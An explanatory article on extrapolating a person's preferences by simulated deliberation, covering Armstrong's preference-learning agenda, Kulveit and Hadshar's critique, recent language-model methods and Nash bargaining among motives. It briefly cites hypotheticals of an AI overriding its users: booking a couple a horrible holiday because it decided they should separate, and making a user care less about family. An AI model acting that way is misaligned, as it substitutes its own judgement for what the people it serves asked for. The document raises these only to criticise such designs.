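# Extrapolated preferences: simulating what a person would conclude after long deliberation

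## What the proposal is and the problem it answers

An extrapolated preference is what a person would prefer after deliberating for much longer, and with far more memory and computing power, than any real person can. In AI alignment, the field that works on getting AI systems to do what people want, one proposal is for an AI to find these preferences by simulation. The AI would learn the many particular things a person wants, simulate the negotiation among them well past the point where the person would have had to stop thinking, and treat the result as what the person truly prefers.

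People's wants can conflict, and the method is meant to address this. Suppose someone could stay in their job, take a year's sabbatical or leave for good. They want the salary and dread explaining a gap to the next employer, but they are also tired, would like a year to themselves and suspect that the whole career was a mistake. An AI assistant told to arrange next year the way this person wants has no single want to follow.

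Milder conflicts are very common. *Self-Regulatory Strategy Use, Efficacy, and Strategy-Situation-Fit in Self-Control Conflicts* (Wenzel, Bürgler and colleagues, 2023) pooled two datasets in which people reported on their experience at moments during ordinary days, and found a self-control conflict in 33.9% of 41,461 reports. In a pilot study, 190 people reconstructed the previous day and listed 508 such conflicts, between two and three each. The largest group (41%) concerned starting something they did not feel like doing. These cases are easier than that of the person weighing a sabbatical, who does not yet know what their goal is. Someone who cannot get off the couch to exercise already knows their goal, and the researchers could ask what had helped them act in line with it.

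Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, sort preferences into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, commitments tied to identity, and abstract values. They draw on a large literature in psychology and economics to show that the layers coexist and can conflict. Listing the layers does not provide a rule for choosing among them, and alignment researchers have often ignored this choice. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) points out that researchers name values, preferences, desires and intentions as targets but rarely distinguish them. When OpenAI trained InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, annotators considered whether answers were helpful, honest and harmless, and the training reduced their feedback to one reward signal.

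### Parts, a world model and an aggregation process

Kulveit and Hadshar (2023), in *The self-unalignment problem*, gave the difficulty a simple form. Their toy model of a person, published in April 2023, has three components:

- a set of parts, p₁ to pₙ, with different goals, motivations or preferences;
- a world model that all the parts share;
- an aggregation process, written Σ, which turns what the parts want into actions, given that world model.

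Kulveit and Hadshar think it useful to treat the parts as agents in some cases and not in others. In the job example, there might be one part for security, one for rest and one for a different life. A person could aggregate these in any way from weighing them carefully to following whichever worry is strongest at the moment, and people seem to differ a good deal in how they do it. In *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, an interview with Filan, Kulveit described an internal dictatorship, in which one part suppresses the others, and a kind of self-editing, in which someone growing older drops childhood wants as foolish. Kulveit's ideal, in *Hierarchical Agency* (2024), is a cooperative arrangement in which the different desires "trust the whole".

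Within this model, "what the person wants" has at least three readings. It could mean the output of the aggregation, which is whatever the person ends up choosing. For someone who keeps putting the decision off, that is another year in the job. It could mean what the individual parts want, which in the example gives three different answers. Or it could mean the output of a Pareto-optimal aggregation. An outcome is Pareto-optimal when no available alternative is better for one part without being worse for another. Formally, suppose each part *i* has a utility function *uᵢ*, which assigns every outcome a number, higher for outcomes that part prefers. Then *x* is Pareto-optimal if there is no available *y* with *uᵢ(y) ≥ uᵢ(x)* for every part and *uᵢ(y) > uᵢ(x)* for at least one.

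This condition rules out little more than wasteful options. Suppose the employer would willingly hold the post open for a year. A sabbatical without that guarantee is then not Pareto-optimal, because adding the guarantee helps the part that wants security without making the others worse off. But staying, leaving and the guaranteed sabbatical can all be Pareto-optimal if each is some part's clear favourite, so choosing among them requires something further.

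Kulveit and Hadshar treat alignment as a relation between two systems, so they can also ask whether a person is aligned with their own parts and choices. They find that under most existing definitions of alignment, the answer is either no or unclear, which is the "self-unalignment" of their title. If alignment means serving every part of a person, many people are not aligned with themselves, because their decisions regularly neglect some of what they want. An AI that copied such a person perfectly would neglect the same things.

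### The four steps

The proposal keeps the parts and replaces the aggregation.

1. **Learn the partial preferences.** A partial preference is a single comparison that a person makes in their own mental model, along one respect, with everything else held fixed: rich rather than poor, say, or a free Monday morning rather than a commute.
2. **Group them into sub-preferences.** A sub-preference is a lasting motive built from many similar partial preferences, and it plays the role of a part in the toy model. Dozens of small comparisons about rent, pensions and gaps in a CV become one motive for security. People also have meta-preferences, which are preferences about which preferences to have or how much weight they should get. "I wish I cared less what my father thinks of my job" is one, and it would lower the weight of a motive.
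3. **Simulate the negotiation.** The sub-preferences bargain over what the person should do. The simulation needs a bargaining rule and a disagreement point, meaning what each side gets if they fail to agree. In the job example the natural disagreement point is drift: the person stays where they are, with nothing settled.
4. **Extend it far beyond human limits.** A real person is bounded, with limited time, memory and computation. The simulation removes those limits or raises them very far, so that the negotiation can take in arguments, facts and imagined futures that the person would never get to.

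The whole procedure is a simulated deliberation, and its output is the extrapolated preference. For the person in the example, that preference might be to take a sabbatical with a right to return and spend half of it trying another trade. It might also be for something they have never considered and would find alarming.

This proposal combines ideas from several authors, and no single paper is its canonical statement. The partial preferences come from Stuart Armstrong's research agenda, which the Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019) presents as a way of leaving most of the inference to the AI. The very long deliberation has precursors in Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition and in a 2012 definition by Paul Christiano. The closest thing to a full description is a short passage by Kulveit and Hadshar,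 who list the proposal as one version of "alignment with the parts". The AI learns what the parts prefer, then replaces the person's own way of aggregating those preferences with a less bounded one. They compare this to replacing majority voting with a more efficient bargaining scheme, or to giving a group of people longer to deliberate.

They describe it in order to criticise it. Their main objection is that the result can conflict with the original aggregation, meaning how the person actually settles things. (In their example, an AI is asked to choose a couple's holiday and books a horrible one because it has worked out that the two should separate.) They grant that bargaining among less bounded parts might work, but see no assurance that the balance among the parts would survive. Some values take more computation to work out than others, so extra capacity may strengthen some parts more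 than others. The motive for security is fairly easy to evaluate, because more savings are better than fewer at almost any depth of thought. It is much harder to work out what would make a life outside the career worthwhile, and it is unclear which motive would gain if both were thought through for a thousand times longer. Questioned by Filan, Kulveit expressed a similar doubt, and did not expect a person put through a few rounds of amplification to stay in the same equilibrium. This is an intuition, and Kulveit and Hadshar leave open whether the old balance ought to survive at all.

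Kulveit and Hadshar also don't think that meta-preferences settle the matter, because the conflict reappears among the meta-preferences. They suspect that a human being has many fixed points, perhaps infinitely many, where a fixed point is a set of preferences that further reflection of the same kind would leave unchanged. If a person has several, the final result may also depend on the order in which arguments, facts or experiences arrive, which is called path dependence. They concede that a good enough specification of the bargaining might solve all this, but writing that specification looks to them like the original problem again. Part of the difficulty is a lack of theory. Game theory describes agents who face each other as equals, but Kulveit argues in *Hierarchical Agency* that no comparably good theory exists for an agent made up of other agents.

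### Obeying, imitating and asking

An AI has simpler options, which Kulveit grouped in 2018 into four possible meanings of alignment with a many-part mind. The AI could use the mind's outputs, such as actions and approvals, without asking the person anything. It could use those outputs and also ask the person questions. It could learn the whole system, including the aggregation process. Or its designers could define its goal indirectly, as trying to do what the person wants it to do, and leave the AI to work out much of what that means. The proposal comes closest to the third option, except that it then discards the person's own way of aggregating.

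Present-day assistants mostly follow instructions, with some interpretation. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains how the company ranks instructions by authority, so that the higher one prevails when OpenAI, a developer and a user disagree. That ranking doesn't help when a single user wants two conflicting things. Askell and Carlsmith's *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how Anthropic wants its model Claude to behave, addresses the individual user in more detail. It asks Claude to attend to the user's immediate desires, final goals, unstated standards, autonomy and long-term wellbeing. It also warns Claude against assuming too much about what the user "really" wants, and tells it to ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous. Simulating the user's deliberation would go well beyond what that warning allows.

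The case for going further is that obedience can serve one part of a person at the expense of the rest. Kulveit and Hadshar imagine someone asking an assistant to help them be more productive at work. The assistant does so by making them care less about friends, family, sports and art. One remedy is to decide in advance which desire counts. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) does this in its test scenarios, where a long-term goal the user really holds conflicts with an immediate preference and the AI is assigned to help with the goal. That seems reasonable for a diet, but in the job example staying and leaving could each be described as the long-term goal.

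Imitation avoids the weaknesses of instructions by learning from what people do. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, compared the two. Their 267 participants chose between lotteries in 13 pairs, wrote a prompt describing their preferences, and then chose in 13 new but similar pairs. An AI that saw only the earlier choices predicted 74% of the new ones, compared with 71% for an AI that saw only the prompt. Two past choices were enough to match the prompt's accuracy. The gap closed when an AI wrote the prompts, which suggests that preferences can be put into words but that people have trouble doing so. When participants had to hand their decisions to one of the two AIs, they picked the better one about as often as they would have by chance.

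The advantage of past choices was largest for people whose decisions broke the standard theory of choice under risk, for instance by preferring a sure prize to a gamble and then switching once both became less likely in the same proportion. So imitation handles inconsistent people comparatively well, but it does this by predicting their inconsistency. Both AIs had to predict what the person would actually pick next. For someone who keeps putting off a career decision, a perfect prediction would be that they will put it off again. The lotteries also resembled earlier ones, whereas most people have no record of past sabbaticals from which an AI could learn.

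Asking the person is the closest alternative to simulation, because the person can actually deliberate. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) describes guided dialogues in which a language model helps people reflect and put their values into words, on the view that people form preferences in new situations through reflection. But the person has limited time to deliberate, and the questions can influence the answers. Kanwal and Tran cite the classic finding that people view a medical treatment more favorably when it is described by its survival rate than by its mortality rate, although the odds are identical. Kulveit worried in 2018 that well-chosen questions can give one part of a person more influence than another. The person with the job would probably answer a question about the mortgage differently from a question about looking back at eighty. A simulation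 also has to present things in some order, but it could, at least in principle, run many orders and compare the results, which no living person can do.

Whether that advantage is worth having depends on whether anyone can compute the outcome, given that the inputs are thousands of half-formed comparisons and the process has no agreed equations. It also depends on whether an outcome computed by an AI would deserve to be called the person's preference if the outcome was that they should leave a job they had just decided to keep.

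## Learning a person's partial preferences

Inverse reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that tries to infer what people want from what they do. It searches for a reward function (a score for every action in every situation) that would make the observed behaviour sensible. Most methods assume that people choose the best option apart from random errors. But Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) point out in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that human errors are often systematic. For example, someone who puts off a career decision every January is making a systematic error, but a method that expects random errors will count each postponement as more evidence that they want to stay.

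### Why behaviour alone is not enough

Armstrong and Mindermann model a person as two components. The reward function *R* gives each action in each state a value between −1 and 1. The planner *p* turns that reward into conduct, and it contains all of the person's skill, habits and biases. Together they produce a policy *π*, which gives the person's action in every state:

*p(R) = π*

An observer sees only the policy. The proof assumes the observer knows that policy perfectly and can predict what the person would do in any situation. Even then, the observer cannot recover *R*, because a planner that ignores its input and always outputs the observed policy *π* is compatible with any reward function.

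Three planner-reward pairs show how much the candidates can differ. Let *R*<sub>π</sub> be the reward function that gives 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else.

- **Fully rational:** the planner picks the action with the highest reward, and the reward is *R*<sub>π</sub>. The person wants exactly what they do.
- **Anti-rational:** the planner picks the action with the lowest reward, and the reward is −*R*<sub>π</sub>. The person unfailingly does what they least want.
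- **Indifferent:** the planner outputs *π* regardless, and the reward is zero everywhere. The person wants nothing.

Suppose someone has stayed in the same job for ten years while talking about leaving. All three pairs fit this record perfectly. So does the explanation the person's friends would give, that the person wants a change but is afraid of it. An AI would protect the job if it acted on the fully rational pair, and get the person out of it if it acted on the anti-rational pair.

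The usual remedy for too many hypotheses is Occam's razor, the preference for simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs an object. In the simplest pair that fits the behaviour, running the planner on the reward produces *π*, so adding one instruction to a program for that pair gives a program for *π*. A few further instructions turn *π* into any of the three pairs above. Each of the three therefore needs a program at most a small constant longer than the simplest pair's, provided the programming language can express these operations briefly.

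The same reasoning applies to a sensible description (*p*, *R*) of the person. Define −*p* as the planner that responds to any reward as *p* would respond to its negative. Then (−*p*, −*R*) produces the same behaviour as (*p*, *R*) and has almost the same length, so we cannot use simplicity to distinguish what someone wants from its exact opposite.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, but do not prove, that the pair people would judge reasonable is more complex than the degenerate ones. Such a pair would have to specify the size of every bias. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and a full account would need to explain why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

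A critic of the paper replied that this argument proves too much, because physicists also have degenerate explanations available, such as a law of nature that just lists everything that happens, and yet simplicity serves them well. The critic added that the reasonable pair might be the simplest way of generating human behaviour. That seems a fair objection to the conjecture, but a much weaker one to the result about negatives. Armstrong conceded that a couple of bits of information would exclude the three degenerate pairs, but expected others nearly as bad to take their place. In *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, he also argues that the comparison with science fails because an AI will act on the preferences it infers, so the choice between two sets that predict the same behaviour matters in practice, while the choice between two physical theories that always make the same predictions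 does not.

On this view, an AI needs normative assumptions about what counts as a preference or a mistake, which it cannot learn from observation alone. People evidently share many of these assumptions, since they often agree about when someone else is being irrational. The philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance" treats a thing as having beliefs and desires because doing so helps to predict it. Armstrong argues in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* that finding preferences in order to satisfy them is a different task from prediction.

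### From mental models to weights

Armstrong's 2019 research agenda starts from the normative assumption that people's preferences are in their mental models. Someone deciding whether to invite a friend to a film has a small model containing little besides the film, themselves and the friend, and judges one version better. Armstrong told the Future of Life Institute that both actions and statements can mislead, but that people who knowingly lie are saying something different from what they are modelling. Because the models are inside the brain, a theorem about behaviour doesn't rule out finding them. Armstrong acknowledges that calling their contents preferences is a choice, which nothing in nature forces anyone to make.

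In *one step hypotheticals* he introduces notation for this idea. A mental model has properties, such as whether a salary arrives in March. Fixing some properties and leaving the rest open defines a set of states *S*. The person's judgement *J(S, S′)* is positive if they think *S* is better than *S′* and negative if worse, and its size is the weight of the preference. For most pairs *J* has no value, because the person has never compared them.

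Many answers to questions are too complicated to count as partial preferences. *Simple and composite partial preferences* gives the example of whether ten firefighters at the Notre-Dame fire should save a relic at a 10% risk that all of them die. Armstrong considers the relic's history, the millions who might value it, the risks that firefighters accept and the years of life they could lose, and narrowly decides against the rescue. These considerations are partial preferences, and his conclusion already combines them. "Should I take a sabbatical?" also calls for this kind of answer, so an AI following the agenda would ask about a free Monday instead.

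The AI also has to know what the elements of a mental model refer to, which is the symbol grounding problem. Armstrong proposes to test this by prediction. If a pattern of brain activity is supposed to mean "rabbit", it should help to predict that a rabbit is nearby or that the person is about to mention one. If a supposed hunger signal mostly precedes sex, the label is wrong. The concepts needn't be sharp. Each has connotations, which are other concepts that usually accompany it. People who want "natural" food, for example, often assume that it is healthy, traditional and non-polluting. When a new product has some of these qualities but not others, the AI can fall back on the connotations. In 2019 this was still a plan, and Armstrong described his work on it as a couple of blog posts.

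At any moment, people have very few of their preferences in mind. Someone filling in a tax form is probably not thinking about their father's opinion of them. Armstrong therefore includes **one-step hypotheticals**, the comparisons a person would make if something prompted them, such as a friend's question or an item on television. A function *f* maps each possible short prompt within some period, say a week, to the mental model and judgement it would evoke. The person only has to think about the prompt and doesn't need to answer it.

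Each prompt must be short and the first in its period, because questions can create preferences as well as reveal them, and a long exchange can create more than a short one. An AI that stood to gain from particular answers could steer the person towards them. The prompts may raise unfamiliar subjects, such as whether a newly discovered tribe of Neanderthals should have human rights, but Armstrong wants a response as close as possible to the person's first reaction. He calls this the "very first tentative step" of Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition.

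Nobody can be asked a question for the first time thousands of times in one week, so an AI could only estimate *f*. Armstrong (2019), in *A small example of one-step hypotheticals*, imagines asking someone to price a small violin. The hypothetical answers average about 5.5, but they vary between morning, midday and evening, and with whether the description includes the word "handmade". In practice the AI would get one or two answers before the questioning changed the person's attitude, and it would have to fill in the rest from patterns in how that person values other things. A reader, tailcalled, asked why the later answers should be the tainted ones, given that people usually trust an opinion more after thinking about it longer. The case for simulated deliberation rests on that intuition, which Armstrong's method goes against.

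Armstrong would give less weight to judgements about extreme cases. Someone might have a firm view about what to do if plants were conscious, but it is unclear whether a conscious plant would still be a plant in the sense they had in mind. He told the Future of Life Institute that contradictions, changes and manipulation in people's values are relatively easy to deal with, and that the hard problem is that values are underdefined. His example is a race of people bred to want slavery very strongly without enjoying it. Most objections to slavery assume coercion, and most people assume that wanting and enjoying go together. Neither assumption holds in this case, so ordinary intuitions don't clearly apply to it.

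**Clustering and generalising.** Next, machine learning groups similar partial preferences and extends each group to situations the person never considered. A fear of being mugged in a particular alley might become an aversion to violence and theft in any possible world, though it would still compare those worlds only by their violence and theft. The proposal treats these generalised groups as sub-preferences.

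Finally, meta-preferences, which are wishes about one's own preferences, raise or lower the weights of those preferences. Someone may want to be thin and also want the piece of cake in front of them. The default procedure does not favour the long-term wish, but many people have a meta-preference that does. A weak meta-preference need not override a strong ordinary preference, and each meta-preference may refer only to preferences below it, which prevents most loops. In *toy model 6 rationality and partial preferences*, Armstrong also considers explaining a contradiction to the person and letting them resolve it, though their answer can depend on the wording of the question.

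In an example with invented numbers, an AI estimates how the person with the job would react to three prompts. The preference for a regular salary over living on savings has a weight of 7 in one phrasing and 5 in another, so it averages 6. The preference for a free Monday over a commute has a weight of 8 on a Monday morning and 2 on a Saturday, so it averages 5. The preference for their father being proud rather than puzzled has a weight of 4 both times. The AI generalises each comparison into a motive and scores three options from 0 to 1 on each motive. The person also wishes they cared less about their father's opinion, and this meta-preference lowers that motive's weight by 3. Armstrong's default is to add up the weighted scores, whereas the proposal would combine the motives through bargaining.

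| Motive | Weight before | Weight after | Stay | Sabbatical | Leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 6 | 6 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Rest | 5 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Father's approval | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| **Total before the meta-preference** | | | **10** | **9** | **5** |
| **Total after the meta-preference** | | | **7** | **8.25** | **5** |

The meta-preference changes the answer from staying to the sabbatical, but this result depends on which hypotheticals go into the average. If the AI had asked about rest only on the Saturday, the sabbatical would have scored 5.25 against 7 for staying, and the meta-preference would not have changed the choice.

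In Armstrong's own worked example, *Full toy model for preference learning*, a robot sorts blue eggs and red cubes into bins. The robot dislikes each step an egg takes along the conveyor belt, but has no preference between eggs on the belt and eggs anywhere else. The procedure puts these two groups on one scale by setting their averages equal, which creates a different problem because some positions on the belt come out as positively good. Armstrong also admits assuming that machine learning would recognise unimportant differences in phrasing as noise.

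### Why Armstrong stops at present preferences

Armstrong wants the result to be a utility function, mainly for stability. Without one, he argues, preferences will drift according to the order in which a person encounters things. For example, someone who trades chocolate mousse for cherry pie, and cherry pie for maple pie, may end up with whichever dessert was offered last. Armstrong would rather fix preferences near where they are now.

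The result is explicitly not a reflective equilibrium, the state in which a person's preferences and meta-preferences all endorse one another. Armstrong objects that such a state is too easy to reach. Someone who is indifferent to everything is already in equilibrium, and so is someone with one very simple goal. Self-consistency doesn't depend on how close a set of values is to the person's original ones, so a process that stops only when it reaches self-consistency could first move arbitrarily far from them. If many different people ended up at the same equilibrium, Armstrong would take that as a sign that the process had discarded most of what they cared about.

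The synthesis corrects factual mistakes. If someone wants to date a particular person only because they wrongly expect it to make them happy and respected, the synthesis keeps the wish for happiness and respect and drops the wish to date that person. It doesn't correct character, so a selfish person's utility function comes out selfish unless they have meta-preferences against selfishness strong enough to change it.

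The proposal for simulated deliberation takes its first steps from Armstrong, who designed them partly to avoid its last step. He classifies leaving a philosopher (or a virtual copy) in a room for 500 years and adopting the conclusions as an indirect proxy for good values, and his own agenda as the direct approach. This doesn't rule out using his steps for a longer deliberation, but his reasons for trusting the output don't carry over, because they depend on staying close to the starting point.

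### Can machine learning generalise a value?

One early reader of the agenda, who valued "positive conscious experience", doubted the generalising step. The reader had no idea how to tell whether an arbitrary physical system contained a mind having such an experience. Extending the value to all possible worlds would require solving a very hard philosophical problem, which standard machine learning did not seem able to do. The reader thought people extend such concepts by doing philosophy, and that an AI might learn to do the same if anyone understood what doing philosophy involves.

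Armstrong agreed that standard machine learning could not do this yet, and replied that the problem belongs under symbol grounding. That moves it to a different part of the agenda but doesn't make it much easier. He tests grounding by prediction, which works for rabbits because someone can check whether a rabbit is there. There is no agreed way to check for experience in an unfamiliar kind of system. If the reader is right that this requires philosophy, then some long deliberation is needed before the sub-preferences are complete. Armstrong later worked on the general problem, which he called concept extrapolation. AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022) gives the example of extending the concept of mass to a world that turns out to obey special relativity.

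Charlie Steiner was sympathetic to the agenda but had a more general worry, which was that it looked to him like a list of hand-designed parts. In *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"*, he compares it to early image recognition, where researchers designed features by hand for years before bigger models with more computing power outperformed them. He particularly distrusted the meta-preferences, because people often say things about how to reason that would be disastrous to implement.

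But Steiner didn't think that a big model trained on prediction would find values by itself either. Human values appear at a certain level of abstraction, above biology and below population statistics, and he expected the pressure to predict accurately to push a very powerful model towards lower-level descriptions. Today, a person who wants to be "healthy" behaves the same as a person who wants to keep their present organs, but if technology let them become cyborgs, the first might be happy to do it and the second would refuse.

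In the discussion that followed, another reader argued that this was just the ordinary problem of generalisation, which AI developers would have to solve anyway. The system could find every reasonable generalisation, construct cases on which they disagree, and ask the person about those cases. Steiner replied that "generalise" covers several tasks, including predicting more answers of the kind already in the training data and giving better answers than the people who supplied the data. The second task requires a model of where those people go wrong, which reintroduces the planner. Steiner also doubted that people's answers about remote situations are reliable enough to decide between the generalisations.

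### What language models now do

Steiner allowed that there might be some way to "cheat" in practice by learning human concepts from text. Language models are the obvious candidate, since they have learned from an enormous amount of human writing. Armstrong had already considered whether writing could supply the missing assumptions in *Learning human preferences* (2020). The theorem applies to writing too, because writing is a kind of behaviour, and an algorithm can predict that someone would write a sentence without treating the sentence as true.

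In Armstrong's optimistic scenario, a few labelled examples of biases and preferences are enough for the algorithm to start learning what people want from psychology and fiction. In the pessimistic one, biases and preferences are too entangled for that, and the algorithm goes back to making mistakes wherever it lacks labels. He thinks anchoring, the effect in the social security experiment, is formally very close to a matter of taste. Sammy Martin suggested in reply that an AI could compare what people do with what they approve of, since the two have different biases. For example, someone might admire every friend who takes a sabbatical but never take one.

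Recent systems mostly rely on the optimistic scenario. *EpiPersona* (2026) shows a language model a conversation, the reply a user chose and the reply they rejected, and asks which stable preference best explains the choice. The instructions define a stable preference in two sentences, as one rooted in the user's persona, values or identity that carries over to other conversations and is unlikely to change with short-term circumstances. This definition is a normative assumption written in plain English, and the model has to fill in the rest from its knowledge of how people talk. *EpiPersona* carries out the first step of the proposal and part of the second, where the AI separates lasting motives from passing moods.

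Other systems put the comparisons into words. *From Weights to Words* (2026) uses a language model to suggest short, general preferences that would favour each of two options, such as a taste for satirical humour. "It has better acting" does not qualify, because it is a judgement of quality. These suggestions are guesses about what somebody might want, so an AI still has to find out which ones a given person holds. In *Personalization and Evaluation of Conversational Information Access* (2026), GPT-4 extracts preferences from a conversation and the participant checks them. This captures only preferences that came up in the conversation, a small part of what Armstrong's hypotheticals would cover.

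*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) is about asking further questions. One of its methods breaks a person's wishes about breakfast into "atomic" preferences and keeps a separate probability for each, which is close to a list of partial preferences. But these probabilities don't measure each preference's weight, or how much it matters to the person. An AI could be 95% sure that someone likes their coffee black and still not know whether they would give up ten minutes of sleep for it.

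*Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) groups preferences using existing psychological categories. A questionnaire measures a person on the 19 values in Shalom Schwartz's theory, and the system then identifies which of them a query involves. This produces something like weighted sub-preferences and makes the trade-offs between them explicit. But because the categories are the same for everyone, a motive as particular as wanting a father's approval would have to fit under a broader heading.

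*Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* takes generalising furthest. Its system first shows the user varied examples of an agent's behaviour and discusses them, then asks about a separate set of examples to reduce its remaining uncertainty, much as Steiner's opponent had proposed. A language model then uses the whole conversation to judge new cases. The dialogue is meant to change the user's mental model by making them reflect, whereas Armstrong uses short questions to try to prevent such changes. The dialogue may produce better-considered values, but it cannot serve as a record of what the person wanted beforehand.

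Meta-preferences don't appear to have a direct counterpart in these designs. A user can tell a language model "I wish I cared less about my father's opinion", but the model then needs a rule for how much to lower the weight. In the table above, a reduction of 3 was enough to change the answer.

The problem of separating planner from reward also remains. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) addresses it by fitting a utility function together with specified ways of falling short of it, so its assumptions about the planner are at least explicit. The study had language models play strategic games after instructing them to adopt particular personas. Preferences inferred from separate elicitation tasks did not consistently account for how the models played. The personas did produce recognisably different priorities, but the estimated weights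 varied between models and between games. The researchers could compare these estimates with the priorities they had written into the instructions, but there are no such instructions for a human being.

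## Negotiation among the sub-preferences

Armstrong's default is to add up a person's weighted motives. Simulated deliberation has the motives bargain instead, which can give a different answer from the same motives.

A smaller version of the job example shows this. Suppose the person cares only about security and adventure, and an AI has learned how well each option serves each motive, on a scale from 0 to 10. Staying scores 10 for security and 2 for adventure, or (10, 2) for short. The sabbatical scores (6, 5) and leaving scores (1, 9).

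### Adding and multiplying

The weighted sum gives an option *x* the value

*W(x) = w₁u₁(x) + w₂u₂(x) + … + wₙuₙ(x)*

where *uᵢ(x)* is the score of *x* on motive *i* and *wᵢ* is the weight of that motive. If both weights are 1, staying gets 12, the sabbatical 11 and leaving 10, so the person stays.

The standard argument for adding utilities comes from the economist John Harsanyi. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) states his theorem for parties who want different things but have the same beliefs about what each policy would lead to. Any Pareto-optimal policy for such parties maximises some weighted sum of their utilities, with weights that stay fixed. The proof uses the fact that if the parties can also pick a policy at random, with any probabilities, the combinations of expected utility they can reach form a convex shape (one without dents). Each point on the outer edge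 of that shape has the highest available weighted sum for some set of weights. The theorem doesn't specify which weights to use.

No choice of weights makes the sabbatical win, even though it is the obvious compromise. If security has weight *w* and adventure has weight 1 − *w*, staying gets 2 + 8*w*, the sabbatical 5 + *w* and leaving 9 − 8*w*. The sabbatical beats staying only if *w* is below 3/7 and beats leaving only if *w* is above 4/9, and no weight meets both conditions because 4/9 is larger than 3/7. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) makes the general point that a weighted sum never selects a compromise lying below the straight line between two extremes. This is consistent with Harsanyi's theorem because the theorem counts gambles as options. A 56% chance of staying and a 44% chance of leaving has an expected score of 6.04 for security and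 5.08 for adventure, slightly better than the sabbatical's 6 and 5.

The mathematician John Nash proposed a different rule in 1950. If *dᵢ* is what side *i* gets at the disagreement point, the Nash bargaining solution is the option that maximises the product of the gains:

*(u₁(x) − d₁) × (u₂(x) − d₂)*

Options that leave either side worse off than its disagreement point are out of the running. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, list the four conditions that single out this rule:

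- Rescaling one side's utilities does not change the outcome.
- The outcome is Pareto-optimal.
- Sides with identical utilities and disagreement points do equally well.
- Removing an option that would have lost anyway does not change the winner.

When the two sides' gains are multiplied, a more even split of the same total scores higher. A deal that gives each side 4 has a product of 16, while one that gives them 2 and 6 has a product of 12, although both add up to 8.

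In the job example, suppose failing to agree is worth nothing to either motive. The products are then 20 for staying, 30 for the sabbatical and 9 for leaving, so the person takes the sabbatical. But failing to agree might instead mean drifting on in the job, which could be worth 5 to security and nothing to adventure. Counting only gains over drifting, staying has a product of 5 × 2 = 10 and the sabbatical 1 × 5 = 5, so the person stays. Leaving is ruled out because it is worth less to security than drifting.

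Now suppose that longer thought enriches the adventure motive, and the AI represents this by doubling all its scores.

| Option | Security | Adventure | Sum | Nash product from (0, 0) | Nash product from (5, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 10 | 2 | **12** | 20 | **10** |
| Sabbatical | 6 | 5 | 11 | **30** | 5 |
| Leave | 1 | 9 | 10 | 9 | out |
| *With adventure doubled* | | | | | |
| Stay | 10 | 4 | 14 | 40 | **20** |
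| Sabbatical | 6 | 10 | 16 | **60** | 10 |
| Leave | 1 | 18 | **19** | 18 | out |

Under the sum rule, the person now leaves. The Nash choices stay the same, because doubling one motive's scores doubles every product. So the outcome depends on the rule, the scale and the disagreement point, even though neither motive's ranking of the options changes.

Under Nash's rule, multiplying all of a motive's scores by the same factor doesn't change the outcome, so a motive can't prevail merely by becoming stronger. A change in one option's score still can change the outcome. If the person thought for longer and realised that leaving was less risky than it looked, its security score might rise from 1 to 4. Its product from (0, 0) would then be 36, enough to beat the sabbatical. That seems right, since learning such things is the reason for deliberating.

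### Where the disagreement point comes from

People who negotiate a salary or a border usually have some idea of what will happen if the talks fail. It is harder to say what it would mean for talks between someone's motives to fail. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, met the same difficulty when they applied Nash's rule to people who do not know which moral theory is right. They treat the theories as the bargainers, with each theory's share of the person's credence as an exponent:

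*(u₁(x) − d₁)^p₁ × (u₂(x) − d₂)^p₂*

The comparison with a single mind is imperfect because a credence is the probability that a theory is correct, and a motive isn't correct or incorrect. But in both problems one agent has to act on conflicting internal demands, and the formula works equally well with the weights of motives as exponents. From (0, 0), the sabbatical wins whenever security has between about 25% and 64% of the total weight, whereas it never won with the weighted sum.

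The exponents also make the result less sensitive to how the AI groups a person's preferences. Without them, an AI that split security into a motive about rent and an identical one about pensions would count security twice. Staying would get 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 and the sabbatical 6 × 6 × 5 = 180, so the person would stay only because the AI split the motive. If the two halves share the original weight, the split makes no difference.

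Greaves and Cotton-Barratt concede that bargaining between theories is only a metaphor, with no obvious fact about what would happen without agreement. Their suggestion is to choose whichever disagreement point gives a satisfactory theory, and they discuss several:

- **The worst available score for each side.** In the job example this is (1, 2). Staying and leaving each give one motive no gain at all, so the sabbatical wins.
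- **A lottery over the sides' favourite options.** With equal weights, this is a coin toss between staying and leaving, worth 5.5 to each motive on average. No definite option gives both of them more, so the toss itself stands.
- **Some outside fact, such as what happens if the person does nothing.** Drift is an example, and from (5, 0) the person stays.

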